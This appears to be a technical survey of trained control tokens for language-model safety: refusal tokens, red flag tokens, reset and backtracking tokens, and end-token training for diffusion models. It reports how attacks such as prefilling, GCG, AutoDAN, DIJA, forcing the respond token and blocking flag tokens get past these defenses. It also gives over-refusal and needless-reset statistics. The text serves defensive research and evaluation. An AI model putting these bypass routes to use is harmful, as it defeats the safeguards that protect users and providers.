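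*What Did I Just Say?* (2026) describes a full-duplex model whose vocabulary includes tokens for managing the conversation. At each step the model predicts either the next piece of its reply or a control token, and it yields the turn by predicting a control token. The model's weights therefore determine when it yields, as they do with an end-of-sequence token, but the model also processes the user's speech while it generates. Other systems use a classifier in front of the model to detect interruptions, so the decision is made outside the model's weights.

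A speech model can generate text faster than the audio plays, so when the user interrupts, the model's text may contain sentences the user hasn't heard. In *What Did I Just Say?*, the model has a third input channel, alongside the user's speech and its own text, that carries the audio as it plays, or a special silence token when nothing is playing. This lets the model continue from the last words the user heard.

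Listeners say "mm-hm" or "right" to show that they are following, not to interrupt. Linguists call these sounds backchannels, and an assistant that stopped at each one would be tiresome to talk to. The model in *What Did I Just Say?* therefore waits briefly before changing what it is doing, to hear whether the user goes on. It keeps talking during that delay, even if the user has said "stop".

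## Trained tokens that label an answer as refused or harmful

Some speech models have control tokens for managing a conversation, and researchers have trained text models to use similar tokens for safety. Without such a token, a program has to interpret the words of an answer to tell whether the model refused. With the token, the server can check for a single vocabulary entry, and an operator can also act on its probability.

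A model generates a refusal token before its answer to indicate whether it is about to decline. It can generate a red flag token anywhere in an answer to indicate that the text is harmful or about to become so. After a refusal token, the model usually goes on to write the refusal, but after a red flag token it continues the harmful answer unless the server intervenes.

### Refusal tokens

A chat model's refusal rate depends heavily on how many refusals its training data contained. To change it, a developer usually has to change the data and retrain the model. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, made the rate adjustable after training. They put a refuse token before every training answer that declined a request and a respond token before every other answer. The fine-tuned model first predicts one of the two tokens, then writes an answer that usually matches it.

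Refusal here covers dangerous requests, but also questions that are too vague, rest on a mistake or need information the model doesn't have. In one example, the question is when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. After the refuse token, the model explains that H. G. Wells wrote the book, but after the respond token it answers that Orwell wrote it in 1952.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. The researchers fine-tuned it on general conversations and on CoCoNot, a dataset with about 10,000 refusals. CoCoNot also has about 1,000 contrast examples, which are requests that the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. The model should refuse 1,000 of the 1,379 test questions and answer the other 379. A larger language model classified each answer as a refusal or not, and its labels matched human labels on about 91% of a sample of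 150.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct refusals, FP is the number of refusals where the model should have answered, and FN is the number of answers where it should have refused. A perfect model scores 1. Most of the test questions should be refused, so a model that refused everything would still score 0.841. Differences of a few hundredths therefore matter more than they appear to.

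The model scored 0.918 without the tokens and 0.940 with them, before anyone adjusted a threshold. The share of answerable questions it wrongly refused fell from 18.2% to 13.3%, and its average score on standard tests of general ability hardly changed. Llama 3.1 improved by a similar amount, from 0.920 to 0.944. A Mistral model gained only 0.003, and its false refusals rose from 12.1% to 14.5%.

The contrast examples prevented more false refusals than the tokens did. Without them, the model refused about a third of the answerable questions whether or not it had the tokens. In a separate experiment, training on refusals of questions about current events also raised the refusal rate on unrelated trivia questions from almost zero to about 15%. Adding an equal number of contrast examples prevented this.

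### Adjusting how often the model refuses

Jain and colleagues used a threshold T between 0 and 1 to choose between the refuse and respond tokens, rather than letting the server choose as it does for any other token. The server emits the refuse token if its probability is above T and the respond token otherwise, so a lower threshold produces more refusals.

An operator can get much the same effect with a logit bias. Suppose the refuse token has probability p, the respond token has the rest, and the server takes the more probable of the two. Adding a bias b to the refuse token's score multiplies its odds by exp(b), so the server picks it when p × exp(b) is greater than 1 − p. Rearranged, the condition is:

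p > 1 / (1 + exp(b))

A bias of 2.2 is thus equivalent to a threshold of about 0.1, and a bias of 4 to a threshold of about 0.018. They are no longer equivalent if the server samples at random. With a bias of 2.2, the server would then pick a refuse token with an original probability of 0.1 about half the time, whereas a threshold gives the same result on every attempt.

The threshold doesn't translate directly into a refusal rate, because the token's probability is not an accurate forecast. The average gap between the token's probability and how often the model emitted it was 0.12. The average gap between the predicted refusal rate and how often the answers were refusals was 0.27. Using a temperature of 2 to make the probabilities less extreme reduced these gaps to 0.11 and 0.23, which suggests that the original model was overconfident. An operator therefore has to find a suitable threshold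 by testing different values on sample questions.

Such trials take little compute because the server runs the model only once per question, to get the probabilities for the opening token. It can then calculate which token each threshold would select, without generating or judging any full answers.

### Five reasons to refuse

A single refuse token makes the model more or less cautious about everything at once. Jain and colleagues also trained a version with five refusal tokens, one for each category in CoCoNot, plus a respond token:

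- **Humanizing:** requests that treat the model as a person, for example by asking for its opinions.
- **Indeterminate:** questions with no settled answer.
- **Incomplete:** questions that leave out something necessary or assume something false.
- **Safety:** requests for harmful help.
- **Unsupported:** tasks that need an ability or information the model lacks.

The operator selects the categories to adjust and sets a threshold. The server finds the most probable of the five refusal tokens and emits it if it belongs to a selected category and its probability exceeds the threshold. Otherwise, the server emits the most probable of the six tokens.

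In one trial, the researchers set a threshold of 0.1 for the humanizing and indeterminate categories, which had the lowest refusal rates across their models.

| Model and setting | F1 | Humanizing requests refused | Indeterminate requests refused | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens, no threshold | 0.935 | 85.2% | 85.6% | 11.6% |
| Five tokens, 0.1 for two categories | 0.946 | 90.1% | 93.6% | 11.9% |
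| One refuse token, no threshold | 0.940 | 87.8% | 85.8% | 13.3% |
| One refuse token, 0.1 | 0.938 | 93.8% | 88.5% | 22.8% |

With five tokens, the threshold raised both refusal rates and added about one false refusal among the 379 answerable questions, while the same threshold with one token added about 36. A logit bias of 4 on the same two categories gave an F1 score of 0.943, below the threshold's 0.946. The researchers chose the thresholds on the same questions used for the final scores, so the gain on new questions will probably be smaller.

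They also tried adding up the probabilities of all five tokens and refusing when the total exceeded a threshold. The best threshold, 0.6, also produced an F1 score of 0.946, but this method doesn't allow separate control of each category.

The researchers tested how independent the categories were by blocking one refusal token at a time. This generally reduced refusals in that token's category and had little effect on the others. Humanizing requests were the exception because they overlapped with other categories. For example, a request for stock tips can also be unsupported, since the model lacks current prices, or a safety matter, since bad financial advice does harm. When the humanizing token was blocked, the model often refused under another label.

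### When the token and the answer disagree

The refuse token makes a refusal likely, but Jain and colleagues warn that it doesn't guarantee one. In one run of the CoCoNot test, the model emitted the refuse token 1,048 times and answered anyway in 29 of those cases (2.8%). It emitted the respond token 323 times and refused in 46 of those cases (14%).

Many of the 29 cases were humanizing requests. When asked for its opinion on climate change, the model began with the humanizing token, wrote that it had no personal opinions, and then summarized the scientific consensus. The judge counted this as an answer, although the disclaimer is arguably what a developer would want. The tokens made the model more consistent. With them, it made the same choice between refusing and answering in all five attempts for 87% of questions, compared with 81% without them.

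The strongest evidence that refusal doesn't depend entirely on the token comes from XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The model with one refuse token declined 16.4% of the safe prompts and 90.5% of the unsafe ones. When the researchers forced it to start its answer with the respond token, it still refused 5.6% of the safe prompts and 63.5% of the unsafe ones. Fine-tuning had evidently taught the model to refuse in ways the token didn't control.

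On XSTest, labels can also complicate measurement. The judge counted some of the five-token model's responses to safe prompts as complying when the model had declined for a reason unrelated to safety. Its low refusal rate of 12.0% may therefore overstate the improvement.

Forcing the respond token would have raised the success rate of someone seeking harmful answers from 9.5% to 36.5% on the unsafe prompts. Jain and colleagues note that a user could attempt this by putting the token at the end of the request or the start of the answer. They argue that users of a company's interface shouldn't have access to the token, but whether they do depends, as with other special tokens, on how the server encodes typed text. The experiments are good evidence that a developer can tune a model's caution, but they assume that users are not malicious and don't test whether the tokens withstand attack.

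### A flag that can appear anywhere

The refusal token comes at the start of the answer, so it depends on the request and not on what the model writes afterward. An attacker who can supply the first words of the answer, a technique called prefilling, skips the point where the model would produce the token. Self-Guard, a method from 2024, instead trains a model to tag its answer as harmful or harmless after finishing it, but a user watching the text arrive may have read the whole answer by then.

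Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Red Flag Tokens*, trained models to emit a special token whenever they are producing harmful content or are about to. They object that the usual safety training has to change a model's output drastically, from a harmful answer to a refusal. They think this makes the model lose some of its abilities and may also leave it vulnerable to attacks that make an agreeable first word likely.

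A flag token requires a much smaller change to the model's output probabilities than refusal training does. Refusal training has to move most of the probability from words that begin an answer to words that begin an apology. If a flag token has a probability of 0.001 at some step, the other tokens can keep the same probabilities relative to each other, and each loses only a thousandth of its own.

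The training examples include harmful answers with the flag inserted partway through, and harmless answers without it. Let π be the model in training and π₀ the original model. Let x be a prompt, y a harmful answer, i the position of the flag and z a harmless answer. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. Training minimizes the sum of three terms:

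- **Flag term:** L(flag) = −log π(flag | x, y before i). This gets smaller as the flag becomes more probable inside a harmful answer.
- **Continuation term:** L(after) = D between π(rest of y | x, y before i, flag) and π₀(rest of y | x, y before i). This keeps what the model writes after the flag close to what the original would have written there.
- **Harmless term:** L(harmless) = D between π(z | x) and π₀(z | x). This keeps harmless answers as they were.

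The total loss is:

L = 3 × L(flag) + 1 × L(after) + 8 × L(harmless)

A model trained with only the flag term could succeed by flagging everything. The harmless term prevents this by penalizing any probability that the model shifts from ordinary words to the flag in a harmless answer. The terms' weights were the same for all three models, but they don't show how much each term influenced training, since the terms can differ in size.

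The continuation term trains the model to continue a harmful answer after flagging it. This helps when the flag is wrong, because the harmless answer continues normally and a server that hides the token can deliver it intact. Reset tokens, covered in the next section, instead make the model follow harmful text with a refusal.

The flag also depends on what counts as harmful in the training data. The researchers acknowledge that an operator could use the same method for censorship.

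### Setting the threshold

The three models were Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral v3 and Phi-3.5, all small by current standards. The researchers counted an answer as flagged when the token's probability rose above 0.01 for Mistral or 0.001 for Llama and Phi.

These thresholds are low because the flag competes with ordinary words at every step. A harmful answer has many places where the flag could go, so its probability at any one of them may be small. Suppose it is 0.001 throughout a harmful answer of 200 tokens. If the server waited for the model to sample the flag, it would catch only 18% of such answers, since 1 − 0.999^200 is about 0.18. If it reads the probability directly, it can catch the answer as soon as that probability crosses the threshold.

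Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also flags more harmless ones. For example, suppose a provider's model writes 10,000 harmless answers and 100 harmful ones. A threshold of 0.01 might catch 80 of the harmful answers and wrongly flag 50 harmless ones, while a threshold of 0.001 might catch 95 and wrongly flag 200. The lower threshold would miss 5 harmful answers instead of 20, but it would wrongly flag 150 more harmless ones, or ten for each additional harmful answer caught. Correct flags would fall from 62% of all flags to 32%, so if the provider ended every flagged answer, most of the answers it cut off would be harmless.

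Longer answers are also more likely to trigger a false alarm, because the server checks the flag after every token. If each harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, a 500-token answer has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm and a 5,000-token answer has a 4.9% chance. A threshold that works for short answers could therefore interrupt long ones too often.

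### What the scores count

The researchers tested the models on 159 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing attacks and defenses. They counted a defense as successful if the model refused or raised the flag. That is reasonable for a provider that uses both, but the scores don't separate refusal from flagging.

To judge the flag by itself, a reader needs its success rate on prompts that the model didn't refuse. Suppose a model refuses 120 of the 159 prompts and flags 30 of the 39 harmful answers that remain. Its combined score is 150 out of 159, or 94%, but the flag caught only 77% of the harmful answers. If an attack stopped the model from refusing and the flag still caught 77%, the combined score would fall to 77%.

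Each prompt in the test accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the success rate, and a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so small differences between defenses could be due to chance.

Checking for a flag is simpler than recognizing a refusal, because a program can read the flag's probability directly, without a second language model to interpret the answers. To count false alarms, someone still has to decide which answers were harmful.

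### How the flag holds up under attack

The design is best suited to defending against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer, because harmful text can trigger the flag no matter who wrote it. In one test, a long conversation about a labor dispute and a climate law ended with a dangerous request and a prefilled agreement to help. The flag's probability stayed low through the model's harmless answers and rose sharply at the harmful content, although the training examples had contained only single exchanges. The researchers found the defense robust to prefilling. They also found that a token that could appear only at the start of an answer was much worse at detecting harm.

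They also found it robust to PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. Rewriting can disguise the request, but an answer useful to the attacker still contains the harmful material.

In repeated sampling, an attacker exploits the randomness of generation by asking many times and keeping any answer that gets through. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer on 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or 87%. A flag that catches nine in ten harmful answers reduces the chance to 18%. Xhonneux and colleagues claim that their method defends better against this kind of attack because it evaluates each answer as well as the prompt. But in the same example, an attacker who could make 1,000 attempts would have an 86% chance of success even with the flag, so the provider would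 also need to limit attempts or block accounts that trigger many flags.

Optimized inputs are a much harder test. An attack called GCG uses the model's weights to search for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to agree to it. The researchers report that their method defends against GCG considerably better than the original model does, but still not very well. The search evidently finds inputs that break the link between harmful text and the flag. Continuous attacks, which alter the numbers that represent the input instead of searching for words, can also get around the defense.

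An attacker with the weights can also remove the refusal direction, a pattern in the model's internal activity that refusal depends on. The flag could in principle survive this, because it doesn't require the model to refuse. The researchers still list such attacks among those that can defeat the method when the attacker has enough access, and they advise against relying on the flag alone in critical uses.

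Fine-tuning attacks retrain a model on harmful examples to weaken its safety training. Even closed models are at risk if the provider lets customers fine-tune them. To counter these attacks, the researchers stored the flag training in a LoRA adapter, a compact set of changes to the model's weights. The provider adds the adapter after the customer has fine-tuned the model.

To be practical, the adapter must not undo legitimate fine-tuning. In a test on grade-school mathematics problems, Llama 3.2 3B solved 24.1% before fine-tuning and 61.0% afterwards. It solved 62.2% with the adapter added and 59.4% with the adapter added twice, so the benefit of fine-tuning remained almost intact. Strengthening the defense against an attacker still made the model somewhat less useful, but the trade-off was much better than without the flag. Combining the flag with adversarial training, which exposes the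 model to attacks during training, worked better than either method alone.

### Acting on the flag

A later revision of the paper tested whether the model could respond to its own flag, using examples in the prompt that showed the model pausing to reflect after a flag. From these examples, the model learned without further training to turn away from a harmful answer, or to correct itself if the flag was mistaken. The flag also worked in languages that the model doesn't officially support, such as Japanese for Llama 3. However, nothing enforces the correction, because it relies on the model following the examples.

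A provider can instead enforce the stop in the server, and it can combine the flag with an external classifier, a separate model that checks the text. The benefit of combining them depends on how often they miss the same answers. Suppose the flag misses 20% of harmful answers and the classifier misses 10%. If their failures are independent, both miss 2%. If the flag misses everything the classifier misses, the combination misses 10%, the same as the classifier alone.

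Xhonneux and colleagues claim that their method reduces correlated failures when combined with a classifier. This is plausible because the flag comes from the model writing the answer, while the classifier has its own weights and training. How often both fail together will vary by classifier, and could increase if an attacker designs inputs to defeat both. Adding the flag takes almost no extra computation because the server already computes its probability along with those of all the other tokens, whereas a classifier has to process the text separately.

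The flag protects people only if the provider reads it before the user sees the text. Holding back a few characters, as servers do for stop sequences, isn't enough, because the flag can appear any distance after the harmful text starts. The provider has to delay the text, perhaps until the answer is complete, or accept that users may see some harmful text before the server stops it. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can hide the flag, block it with a logit bias or delete the code that checks for it. The model will then write the rest of the harmful answer, as it was trained to do.

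## Trained tokens that end or undo a harmful answer

A red flag token labels a harmful answer but leaves the text in place. Other trained tokens are instructions to delete everything so far, go back a certain distance, or stop writing. The model's own predictions still determine when these tokens appear. Most also need a server to carry out the deletion, because a language model can't delete a token it has already written.

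### The reset token

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to emit a reset token after an unsafe beginning and then write a new answer. The unsafe text stays in context while the model writes the new answer and may help it recognize what to avoid. If the finished output contains a reset token, the server deletes the token and everything before it, so the user receives only the new answer.

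Cundy and Ermon's earlier design used a backspace token that deleted one token at a time and could appear any number of times. Zhang and colleagues allowed only a single full reset so that they could use standard training methods.

Training had two stages. The first used prompts that came with both a safe and an unsafe answer. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the safe answer, y⁻ the unsafe one and u an opening portion of y⁻. Averaged over the examples, the loss is:

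L = −log π(reset, y⁺ | x, u) − log π(y⁺ | x)

The first term teaches the model to reset and answer safely once it has written u. The second is ordinary training on the safe answer. Neither term trains the model to write u, so the training doesn't make unsafe openings more likely. To choose u, the researchers took random openings of the unsafe answer until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled one unsafe. They wanted the model to reset early, but not before the text showed any sign of harm.

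The second stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor one over the other. There were two kinds of pair:

- **When to reset:** the model should prefer u, then a reset, then y⁺ over the complete unsafe answer y⁻.
- **When not to reset:** the model should prefer the complete safe answer y⁺ over an opening of y⁺, then a reset, then y⁻.

The two answers in each pair share an opening. DPO compares the probabilities of whole answers, so the probability of the shared opening cancels out, and the comparison depends only on the probabilities of the text that follows.

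### Fewer unsafe answers, but many needless resets

The researchers started from base versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which had no safety training. They trained one copy of each with reset examples and another on the same data without them, then gave all four models 1,033 harmful prompts from four test sets. After both training stages, the Llama copy trained without reset examples gave unsafe answers to 5.2% of the prompts (about 54), compared with 1.5% (about 15) for the copy trained with them. For Gemma, the rates were 10.8% without reset examples and 6.1% with them. The abstract of the September 2024 version gives the Llama rate without reset examples as 6.1%, but the results for the four test sets add up to 5.2%.

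Llama Guard 2 selected the training examples and judged the answers, so these figures measure safety as that classifier defines it. Gemma's unsafe answers rose from 5% to 8% on one of the four sets. General helpfulness changed little on a ten-point test, with Llama going from 6.68 to 7.12 and Gemma from 5.20 to 4.96.

After the first training stage alone, Llama reset in only 0.2% of answers and Gemma in 2.4%. After DPO, they reset in 49.9% and 60.6% of answers to the same harmful prompts. These rates are far higher than the share of unsafe answers from the baseline models, so many of the resets must have deleted harmless text. In one example, the model refused with a line adapted from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then reset and refused again.

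The second kind of preference pair may be partly responsible. The answer to avoid contains a needless reset but also ends in unsafe text, so the model can learn to avoid the unsafe ending without learning that the reset was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues mention making the text after the reset safe too, which would isolate the error, but they did not try it.

On the harmful prompts, resets made users wait about one second longer on average for the first text they could keep, and reduced the server's usable text per second by about 12%. A logit bias of −5 on the reset token removed most of this slowdown and kept safety at a similar level, while a bias of −20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers. On ordinary prompts the models almost never reset, so throughput hardly changed.

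As with the red flag token, a provider that wants to stream answers has to either delay each one until it is complete or risk showing text that it later has to withdraw.

### The every-step argument

An ordinary refusal mostly depends on the first few words of the answer. The model can emit a reset token at any point, so Zhang and colleagues compare the reset token to a classifier that rechecks the partial answer after every token. An attacker has to suppress the reset token at every step, not only the first.

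If the chance of a reset is r at each step and the steps are independent, the chance that the model produces n harmful tokens without a reset is (1 − r)^n. With r at 5% and n at 100, this is about 0.6%, so even a weak detector would stop almost every long harmful answer.

To test this, the researchers assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and knew about the defense, but could not put a reset token in the prompt or change its probability through the server's settings. They used prefilling and GCG, which also featured in the tests of the red flag token, and two other attacks:

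- **AutoDAN** has a language model rewrite hand-made jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.
- **The adapted attack** extends GCG to search for a string that also makes the reset token unlikely throughout the answer. It ran for up to an hour per prompt, about four times the usual computation.

The table gives attack success rates for models trained with both stages. The reset rate is the share of answers in which the model emitted the token.

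| Model and attack | Success without reset training | Success with reset training | Reset rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prefilling | 85.0% | 2.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama, GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 69.0% |
| Llama, AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Llama, adapted attack | 73.0% | 21.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemma, prefilling | 50.4% | 11.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemma, GCG | 77.0% | 32.0% | 53.0% |
| Gemma, AutoDAN | 82.0% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
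| Gemma, adapted attack | 82.0% | 27.5% | 34.5% |

The reset token reduced every attack's success rate, and the adapted attack did about as well as plain GCG, which supports the claim that the token is hard to suppress at every step. But except for prefilling on Llama, the success rates were far higher than the independence calculation would suggest.

### Why the steps are not independent

Each step of an answer depends on the same prompt and the text before it, so a prompt that hides the harm from the model at one step will probably hide it at the next. If half of all harmful answers have a 10% chance of a reset at each token and the other half have none, the average chance is 5%, but about 50% of the answers get through 100 tokens without a reset. If every answer had a 5% chance at each token, only about 0.6% would get through.

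The decoding method can also invalidate the calculation. Under greedy decoding, a reset token with a 5% probability at every step never appears if some other token is always more probable. An attacker therefore only has to keep the reset token less probable than the best alternative at every step.

AutoDAN beat the adapted attack on both models even though it was not designed to suppress the reset token. Its prompts are long and resemble hand-written jailbreaks, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that they succeed because they look nothing like the training prompts. They similarly suggest that GCG beat prefilling because the odd string it adds may put the model in a state that did not occur in training. If so, an attacker can defeat the token with an unfamiliar kind of prompt, without targeting the token.

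The argument also assumes that the answer after a reset is safe. Under AutoDAN, Llama reset in 84.5% of answers, so at most 15.5% of answers could have been unsafe without a reset. The attack succeeded in 37.0% of cases, so at least 21.5% of all answers, or more than half of the successful attacks, were unsafe despite a reset.

As the researchers mention in a footnote, the provider can remedy this failure simply by treating the reset token as a stop signal, discarding whatever the model writes next and returning a fixed refusal. That would have limited AutoDAN's success on Llama to 15.5%. It would have helped much less with Gemma, which reset in only 23.5% of its answers to the same attack. The fixed refusal would also turn every needless reset into a refused request, whereas the second answer gives the model another chance to help.

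Reset training also protects less when users can retry a prompt. When the server sampled at random instead of greedily, Llama with reset training gave an unsafe answer 2.8% of the time. Over ten attempts, it gave at least one unsafe answer on 16% of prompts, compared with 66% without reset training. The rate would have been 25% if every attempt on every prompt had the same 2.8% chance of failure, but failures clustered on certain prompts. For Gemma, reset training reduced the ten-attempt rate from more than 80% to 39%. Zhang and colleagues say these rates are still far from what users expect of a safe model.

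### Going back part of the way

A reset is wasteful when only a small part of a long answer is harmful, such as one offensive comment after several pages of good code. In *BSAFE* (March 2025), Sel, Li and colleagues at Google and Virginia Tech trained models to replace only the harmful passage.

After writing a harmful passage, a BSAFE model corrects it in four steps:

1. It emits a backtrack token.
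2. It copies out the harmful passage, which identifies the text to remove.
3. It emits a replace token and writes a safe substitute.
4. It continues with the rest of the answer.

There can also be a separate token for each policy, such as racism or sexism, so an operator can set a different logit bias for each. For example, a medical researcher could turn off the correction of medical information and leave the other corrections on.

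Gemma 2 27B generated 128,000 questions and answers for training, with harmful passages at various points and safe replacements. The tests used prefilled answers that began helpfully and then turned harmful, and Gemini 2.0 judged whether the model continued the harm. On 100 such examples, attacks succeeded 52% to 69% of the time against four ordinary instruction-tuned models and 6% to 9% of the time against the BSAFE models. On a separate set of 300 harmful prompts, the rates were 61.0% to 77.0% for the ordinary models and 5.0% to 6.3% for the BSAFE models.

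Attacks succeeded on 45% of the 100 examples against a resetting model, compared with 9% against BSAFE on the same base model, Gemma 2 9B. But the resetting model was trained with a method by Qi and colleagues, not the two-stage training that gave Zhang and colleagues' models their high reset rates. The result therefore doesn't establish that BSAFE beats a resetting model trained in two stages.

### Keeping the tokens through fine-tuning

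Customers who train a model further can erase its safety behavior without intending to. One protection limits how far this training can move the first few tokens of an answer from what the original model would produce, but leaves the middle of the answer unprotected. Sel and colleagues instead used the backtracking tokens to decide where to apply the limit.

At each position in the new training text, the method adds up the probabilities that the original BSAFE model gives all its backtracking tokens. If the total is above 0.01, training keeps the new model's probabilities for those tokens close to the original ones. Everywhere else, the model learns from the new text as usual.

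They fine-tuned the BSAFE version of Gemma 2 9B on 100 harmful examples, with 25 passes over the data. When they attacked it with prefilled answers to the set of 300 prompts, 7.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 80.3% when the model instead had the protection for the first few tokens. The gap was smaller on their own 100 examples, where the success rates were 12% and 28%. Like the red flag adapter, the method suits a provider that runs fine-tuning for its customers.

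### Naming the violation and the distance

Copying out the harmful passage takes time and makes the model write it twice. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with two tokens, one for the category of violation and one for the number of tokens to delete. If the harmful passage is 12 tokens long, the model emits the category token and the "back by 12" token, then continues as if the passage weren't there.

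The deletion affects only the output. The model's internal state isn't rewound, so the harmful passage stays in its context, as it does after a reset. The software that delivers the answer removes the last 12 tokens before the command and sends what follows. To keep the user from seeing the passage, it has to hold back at least as many tokens as the model may delete. Each correction took about 70 fewer tokens than with BSAFE, or roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds less on a hosted model.

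The paper also changed the training data, because BSAFE's data had made ordinary answers worse. The original tests had covered only mathematics, where scores hardly changed. But when a stronger model compared answers to real chat requests, it preferred the BSAFE-trained model's answers in only 28.2% of cases and the standard model's in 71.8%. The new method, BSAFE+, inserts a harmful passage into a good answer that the model wrote itself. The original answer then provides both the exact distance to go back and a natural continuation. With this data, the split was nearly even, at 49.4% to 50.6%.

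After this supervised stage came reinforcement learning, in which the model generated its own answers and another language model, the critic, checked them for violations. Each answer received one reward:

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without going back | +1.0 |
| Deleted a real violation and continued well | +1.0 |
| Deleted a real violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
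| Deleted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in the answer | −1.0 |

The rewards determine how sure the model should be before it goes back. Let q be the probability that the passage is a violation, and suppose that the rest of the answer is safe and every correction works. Going back earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and carrying on earns (1 − q) − q, so going back is better when q is above 43%. If only half the corrections work, the threshold rises to 52%.

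The researchers tested five models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families on harmful chat requests, both as written and with harmful text inserted partway through the model's answer. The ranges below cover all five models.

| Training | Attack success, text inserted mid-answer | Attack success, plain harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction tuning | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 61–72% | 22–25% |
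| Circuit breakers | 13–18% | 17–21% |
| BSAFE+ data only | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| BSAFE+ data and reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts a model's internal activity when it is about to write something harmful, which leaves incoherent text. The BSAFE+ examples alone were enough against inserted text. Adding reinforcement learning helped against plain requests, perhaps because the model then trained on its own mistakes instead of on inserted passages. The critic used in the reinforcement learning didn't have to be very accurate. With one that was right 82% of the time, attacks using plain requests still succeeded in only 2% to 4% of cases.

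The paper reports that GCG succeeded in 4.7% of attempts on one set of prompts and 4.3% on another, and that adapting the attack to suppress the backtracking tokens changed neither figure. This is a better result than the reset token's, although the models and test conditions differ. The main tests also leave out AutoDAN, the most successful attack on the reset token.

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning also taught the models to avoid writing harmful text at all, but their follow-up test supports this only weakly. When they prevented one model from emitting any backtracking tokens, the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% of the instruction-tuned version. Most of the protection therefore came from deleting harmful text after the model had written it. One possible reason is that a successful correction receives the same reward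 as an answer that never needed one. As with the red flag token, anyone who controls the server can block these tokens, or leave them on and read the text that the software would have deleted.

### Stopping in diffusion language models

All of these methods assume that the model writes from left to right. Diffusion language models, such as LLaDA and Dream, instead start with a sequence of blanks, called masks, and fill them in over many steps:

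1. The server creates an answer of a fixed length in which every position is a mask.
2. The model computes token probabilities for all the masked positions at once.
3. The server chooses some of the positions, often those where the model is most confident, and fills them.
4. The process repeats until no masks are left.

The end-of-sequence token serves as padding here. The length is fixed in advance, so when an answer is short, the model fills the remaining positions with end tokens. A single answer can contain hundreds of them.

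A model's ability to fill in text in any order gives attackers an opening. In the DIJA attack, an attacker supplies a partly written harmful text with masks in the gaps, and the model completes it. A refusal at the start of the answer doesn't help, because the attacker has already written that part.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, a paper from September 2025, trained diffusion models to put the end token wherever harmful text would otherwise go. Ordinary training for these models masks a random share λ of the tokens in a text and asks the model to restore them. The loss is:

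L = −(1/λ) × Σ log q(target at i | the partly masked text), summed over the masked positions i

A2D keeps the original token as the target for safe answers, but changes the target at every masked position to the end token for harmful ones. λ varies between 0 and 1, so the model trains on both nearly blank and nearly finished answers. The researchers used 1,733 harmful examples and 1,288 safe ones. The change added no computation to training or generation.

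They compared A2D with ordinary refusal training and with VRPO, a form of preference training for diffusion models. The averages below cover five attacks, including DIJA.

| Model | Original, average | Refusal training, average | VRPO, average | A2D, average | DIJA before A2D | DIJA after A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 60.2% | 51.5% | 21.6% | 6.8% | 82.9% | 1.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 58.4% | 49.6% | 48.6% | 9.1% | 82.7% | 3.5% |
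| Dream | 40.2% | 36.4% | 22.7% | 2.8% | 84.4% | 0.0% |

Refusal training hardly affected DIJA, which still succeeded in about 80% of attempts or more. A2D kept the attack's success rate below 4% for all three models, whether the server filled the masks from left to right, from right to left, at random or in order of the model's confidence. In a harsher test, Jeung and colleagues supplied a harmful text that was complete except for one sentence. A2D reduced the success rate to nearly zero, while on Dream the rate was above 60% with every other method.

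Attacks that disguise the request succeeded more often. ReNeLLM, which hides the request inside a task such as completing code or filling in a table, still succeeded in 16.7% of attempts on LLaDA and 22.1% on LLaDA-1.5. A model can replace harmful text with an end token only if it recognizes the text as harmful. AutoDAN exposed the same weakness in the reset token.

An unused symbol, the common word "the" and the rarer word "claim" all gave similar protection when used as the signal in place of the end token. But the model scored between 55.3% and 60.5% on a test of general knowledge with these signals, compared with 63.2% with the end token. The researchers think the end token does less damage because the model already writes long runs of it in ordinary answers.

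### Reading the end token's probability

In a model trained this way, the probability of the end token rises as harmful content appears, so a server can use it as a warning. Jeung and colleagues measured this probability at the first masked position, before the model had written anything, and ended the answer if the probability exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 rejected harmful requests six times faster than when it generated a full answer, and it wrongly rejected 1.6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. At 0.8, it was 19.3 times faster than with full generation, with somewhat more false rejections.

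Without the threshold, A2D caused no false refusals on that set of harmless requests. Results were less favorable on 70 longer prompts that looked harmful but weren't. LLaDA's compliance rate fell from 55.7% to 47.1% after A2D training, although LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%. Dream complied with only 14.3% of them even before the training.

When a model refuses by producing an end token, the user may receive an empty answer or one that breaks off, with no reason given. A program can't tell from the token alone whether the model had finished or had stopped because of harmful content. A separate refusal token would distinguish the two cases, but it would reduce general ability, as the unused symbol did.

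### Signals that fade before they count

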